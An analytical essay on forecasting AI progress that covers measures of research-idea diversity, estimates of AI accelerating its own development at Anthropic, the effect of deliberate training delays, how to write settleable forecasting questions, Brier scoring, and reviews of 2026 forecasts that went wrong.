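Researchers treated each noun in a paper's title or abstract as an idea. A noun is established in a year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It counts as dead after three years without that status, though it can become active again later. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the number of active ideas in successive periods, separated by the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer architecture in 2017 and recent large language models.

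Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of active ideas, but the number later fell below the fitted curve. The drop was small after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. With large language models, the number has begun to bend downwards before reaching its new ceiling, though Lu and colleagues say the data since 2022 are too limited to be sure. They found a similar cycle in structural biology.

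They attribute the declines to concentration. Of 918,862 changes in researchers' main subfields, 54% were moves into AI. The Gini coefficient of keywords, which is 0 when papers cover topics evenly and close to 1 when nearly all of them cover a few topics, rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. If researchers converge on one method, the field may lose the variety of ideas they need to develop the next one.

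Noun counts probably don't help predict capability over the next few years. They appear to have dipped since 2022, during the fastest growth in measured capability so far. Much of that growth came from doing more of what already worked, which requires few new words. "Reasoning" and "reinforcement" were common nouns long before anyone built a reasoning model. Conversely, the name of a popular product can spread through thousands of abstracts without any technical advance. Leading developers also keep many of their methods out of papers.

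The end of the series is also the hardest part to measure. A noun counts as established only with evidence from the following year's papers, so nouns that first appeared in 2025 could not yet qualify in a dataset that ends that year. This could explain some of the latest dip, depending on how the researchers handled it.

The study provides stronger evidence about the variety of published research than about the pace of AI. If variety affects capability, it probably does so over about five years, the time that has separated past breakthroughs, and capability indices cover only one such cycle. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that neither publication data nor peer review can reliably identify the next breakthrough in advance.

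### AI speeding up AI research

In late 2026, the possible cause with the most direct evidence is AI's contribution to its own development, which would make progress faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

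Cotra explains why doubling the overall rate of progress would require a much larger boost to researchers. Suppose algorithms and training compute each contributed half of past growth. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

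Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research labour when experimental compute is fixed, so a two- to threefold increase in progress requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put the boost at about 12-fold. Faster research could also produce better models, which would speed up research further.

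Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers the strongest objection. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but developers also use compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly produced more ideas would have good reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli assumes that

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

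and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. If labour and research compute rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the software speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves 44% for AI.

The dispute matters for forecasts because a chip shortage would weaken a speed-up that needs ever more experimental compute, while a speed-up that came mainly from research labour could continue. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance compute would not hold AI-driven research back, the opposite of what Whitfill and colleagues assume. An experiment that gave similar teams different amounts of compute could help show which view is right, but developers have little reason to publish the results.

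AI is also limited in what it can learn to do. Newsroom America, relaying an MIT Technology Review article, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is difficult to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If researchers still have to make those choices themselves, further automation of coding will help less and less.

The most direct signal is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's staff. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began to forecast from coding uplift by extrapolating how long uplift minus one takes to double. A 1.5-fold uplift, for example, becomes twofold after one doubling and threefold after the next. But most uplift figures are employees' own estimates, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

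Public scores show changes of pace late. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. METR dates the change to October 2025, but ten months later Epoch AI's public data still showed no clear second acceleration of the whole frontier.

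### Deliberate delays

Developers could also slow down on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the industry must improve its models more slowly. In November, Anthropic, which Amodei runs, announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

Delaying the training run would barely affect the pace of progress, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues, so the postponed run can use what its researchers learn in the meantime.

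Waiting periods have a larger effect in the model because they slow the cycle in which each new AI helps build the next.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days before a new model may help with capabilities research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, for every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

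These are medians of very wide distributions, and the 14-day figures assume that the developer keeps the rule in place throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. The same model had just failed to predict the speed-up at Anthropic. The group favours a much longer pause, so it has some reason to see short delays as inadequate, but its explanation of why they do little is plausible.

Announcements give the earliest signal of a pause. The effect on scores would follow months later, when the delayed model would otherwise have come out, and would be almost impossible to see. At 15 ECI points a year, three days of progress is about 0.1 points. Even a six-week pause across the whole frontier would forgo only 1.7 points, and ordinary gaps between records often last that long. Rivals would also keep advancing unless they joined the pause. A plateau large enough to detect would probably require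 a long pause by several developers, which depends more on politics than on anything measured in a capability series.

### Asking a question that can be settled

"Will AI progress slow down in 2027?" is a poor forecasting question because people could disagree about the answer even in 2028. A usable version specifies the index, the size of the change, the dates and the source:

*Will the highest ECI score of any publicly released model rise by fewer than 8 points between 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028, according to Epoch AI's table of 1 March 2028?*

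Taking both scores from the same table prevents an update to the index from looking like progress. The two-month wait gives Epoch AI time to test models released in late December. The question should also state what happens if Epoch AI stops publishing the index.

A threshold of 8 points separates an ordinary bad year from a real slowdown fairly well. If yearly gains averaged 15 points with a standard deviation of 3, the chance of a gain below 8 would be about 1%. If the pace halved on 1 January, the chance would be 57%. But if it halved in July, the expected gain would be 11.25 points and the chance only 14%, so an answer of "no" would not show that the pace had stayed the same. An update could also stretch the scale, so it may be safer to set the threshold at half of the gain during 2026, measured on the same table.

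The Brier score measures how good a set of probability forecasts was:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives the slowdown a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A 40% forecast scores 0.16 and 0.36 in the same two cases.

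Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its true probability is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², where lower is better. The slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

We can learn little about forecasters' skill from a single question. Suppose that forecasters answer 20 such questions about different periods and indices, and that four of the periods contain a slowdown. One forecaster answers 20% every time. The others answer 70% when they see warning signs and 10% when they don't, but they make their forecasts at different times.

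| | Always 20% | Six months ahead | One month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdowns with a warning | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| False alarms | 0 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The forecaster who waits until the last month clearly has the best Brier score, and the one who warns six months ahead scores slightly worse than someone who ignores the evidence. But a government that needs three months to prepare can use only the early warnings. Four of the ten early warnings were right, so acting on them is worthwhile if preparation costs less than 40% of the damage it would prevent.

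Forecasters should report lead time and false-alarm rate for the same set of forecasts, because either figure is easy to improve on its own. Someone who has predicted a plateau every month since the claims of late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall will eventually be right, with years of lead time, but after many false alarms. A forecaster can also keep the false-alarm rate low by never giving a warning.

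### Where the 2026 time-horizon forecasts went wrong

In January 2026, one forecaster made a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which it later revised to 12.0. The forecaster decided that the prediction had been much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours.

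The revised forecast may turn out to be further off than the original. In November, the best models could reportedly complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the original median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the revised forecast was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. This comparison is rough, and the year isn't over, but the measurement that prompted the revision had a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence for such a large change.

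Much of the difficulty was in choosing which trend to extend. The table extends Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from its release to the end of 2026 using METR's published doubling times.

| | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 26 hours | 62 hours |
| Version 1.1 tasks | 45 hours | 122 hours |

Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 multiplies the forecast by about 2.5, and switching from the older tasks to the new ones roughly doubles it. The original median forecast of 24 hours was close to what the trend from 2023 gives on the older tasks. It was therefore too low partly because it gave too little weight to the earlier acceleration, and partly because the set of tasks changed. The error can be explained without a new change of pace in 2026, because the trend from 2023 on the new tasks comes close to the reported result.

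### Forecasts of AI-driven research

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed more abruptly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group also shortened its estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. In August, Lifland and his co-authors reported that their dates had barely moved and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

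Twelve weeks later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. That matches the earlier figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. A 4% forecast for an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

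All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's previous forecast, the earliest among them, was an even chance before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

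Several methods support the new dates. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste (skill at choosing experiments) gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and employees' reports of uplift give mid-2028. These methods are not fully independent, because several rely on information from Anthropic.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the group's existing model many times and keeping only the simulated histories in which AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. At most 4% of the histories qualify, so the forecast relies on the extreme cases of a model that has just failed. The date moves later if the histories must also match a speed-up by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026.

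The original forecast seems to have missed a change of pace. Extending the time-horizon trend would not have revealed that AI was about to contribute much more to research, and Anthropic's internal data were not public. The group considered several explanations for its model's error but reached no firm conclusion. The measure could also be flawed. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is below about 1.45, and the model's error was smaller than it appears.

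Greenblatt has been wrong in both directions. He thought very fast progress was plausible for 2025, but it did not happen. According to Mowshowitz, he then expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and he apparently underestimated the change of pace that followed.

An older and less precise forecast has held up better. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. By November 2026, horizons had reached that range, and METR was attributing most of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI. The forecast tied the change to a measurable level of capability instead of a date, so it didn't depend on choosing the right trend. But "substantial" is vague enough that people can disagree about whether the forecast has fully come true.

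### Forecasts of a slowdown

Most forecasts of a slowdown are for years still to come. Whitfill and colleagues expect compute growth to slow only from about 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that natural text data will run out at around the same time. Repeating this decade's growth in the compute used for initial training would then take until about 2050. The essay also suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities that models already have, and so could not make up for the shortfall. Rapid progress in 2026 is little evidence for or against these forecasts, though the recent growth in AI companies' revenue makes the funding limit less likely to apply so soon.

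*My AI Predictions for 2027* includes two predictions that can be checked sooner. The first is that AI will not have fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, which contradicts what the AI Futures Project now considers likely. The second is that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by then. METR's findings already count against the second prediction, but the author could reply that people still direct the research, and the prediction includes no measure that would settle the dispute.
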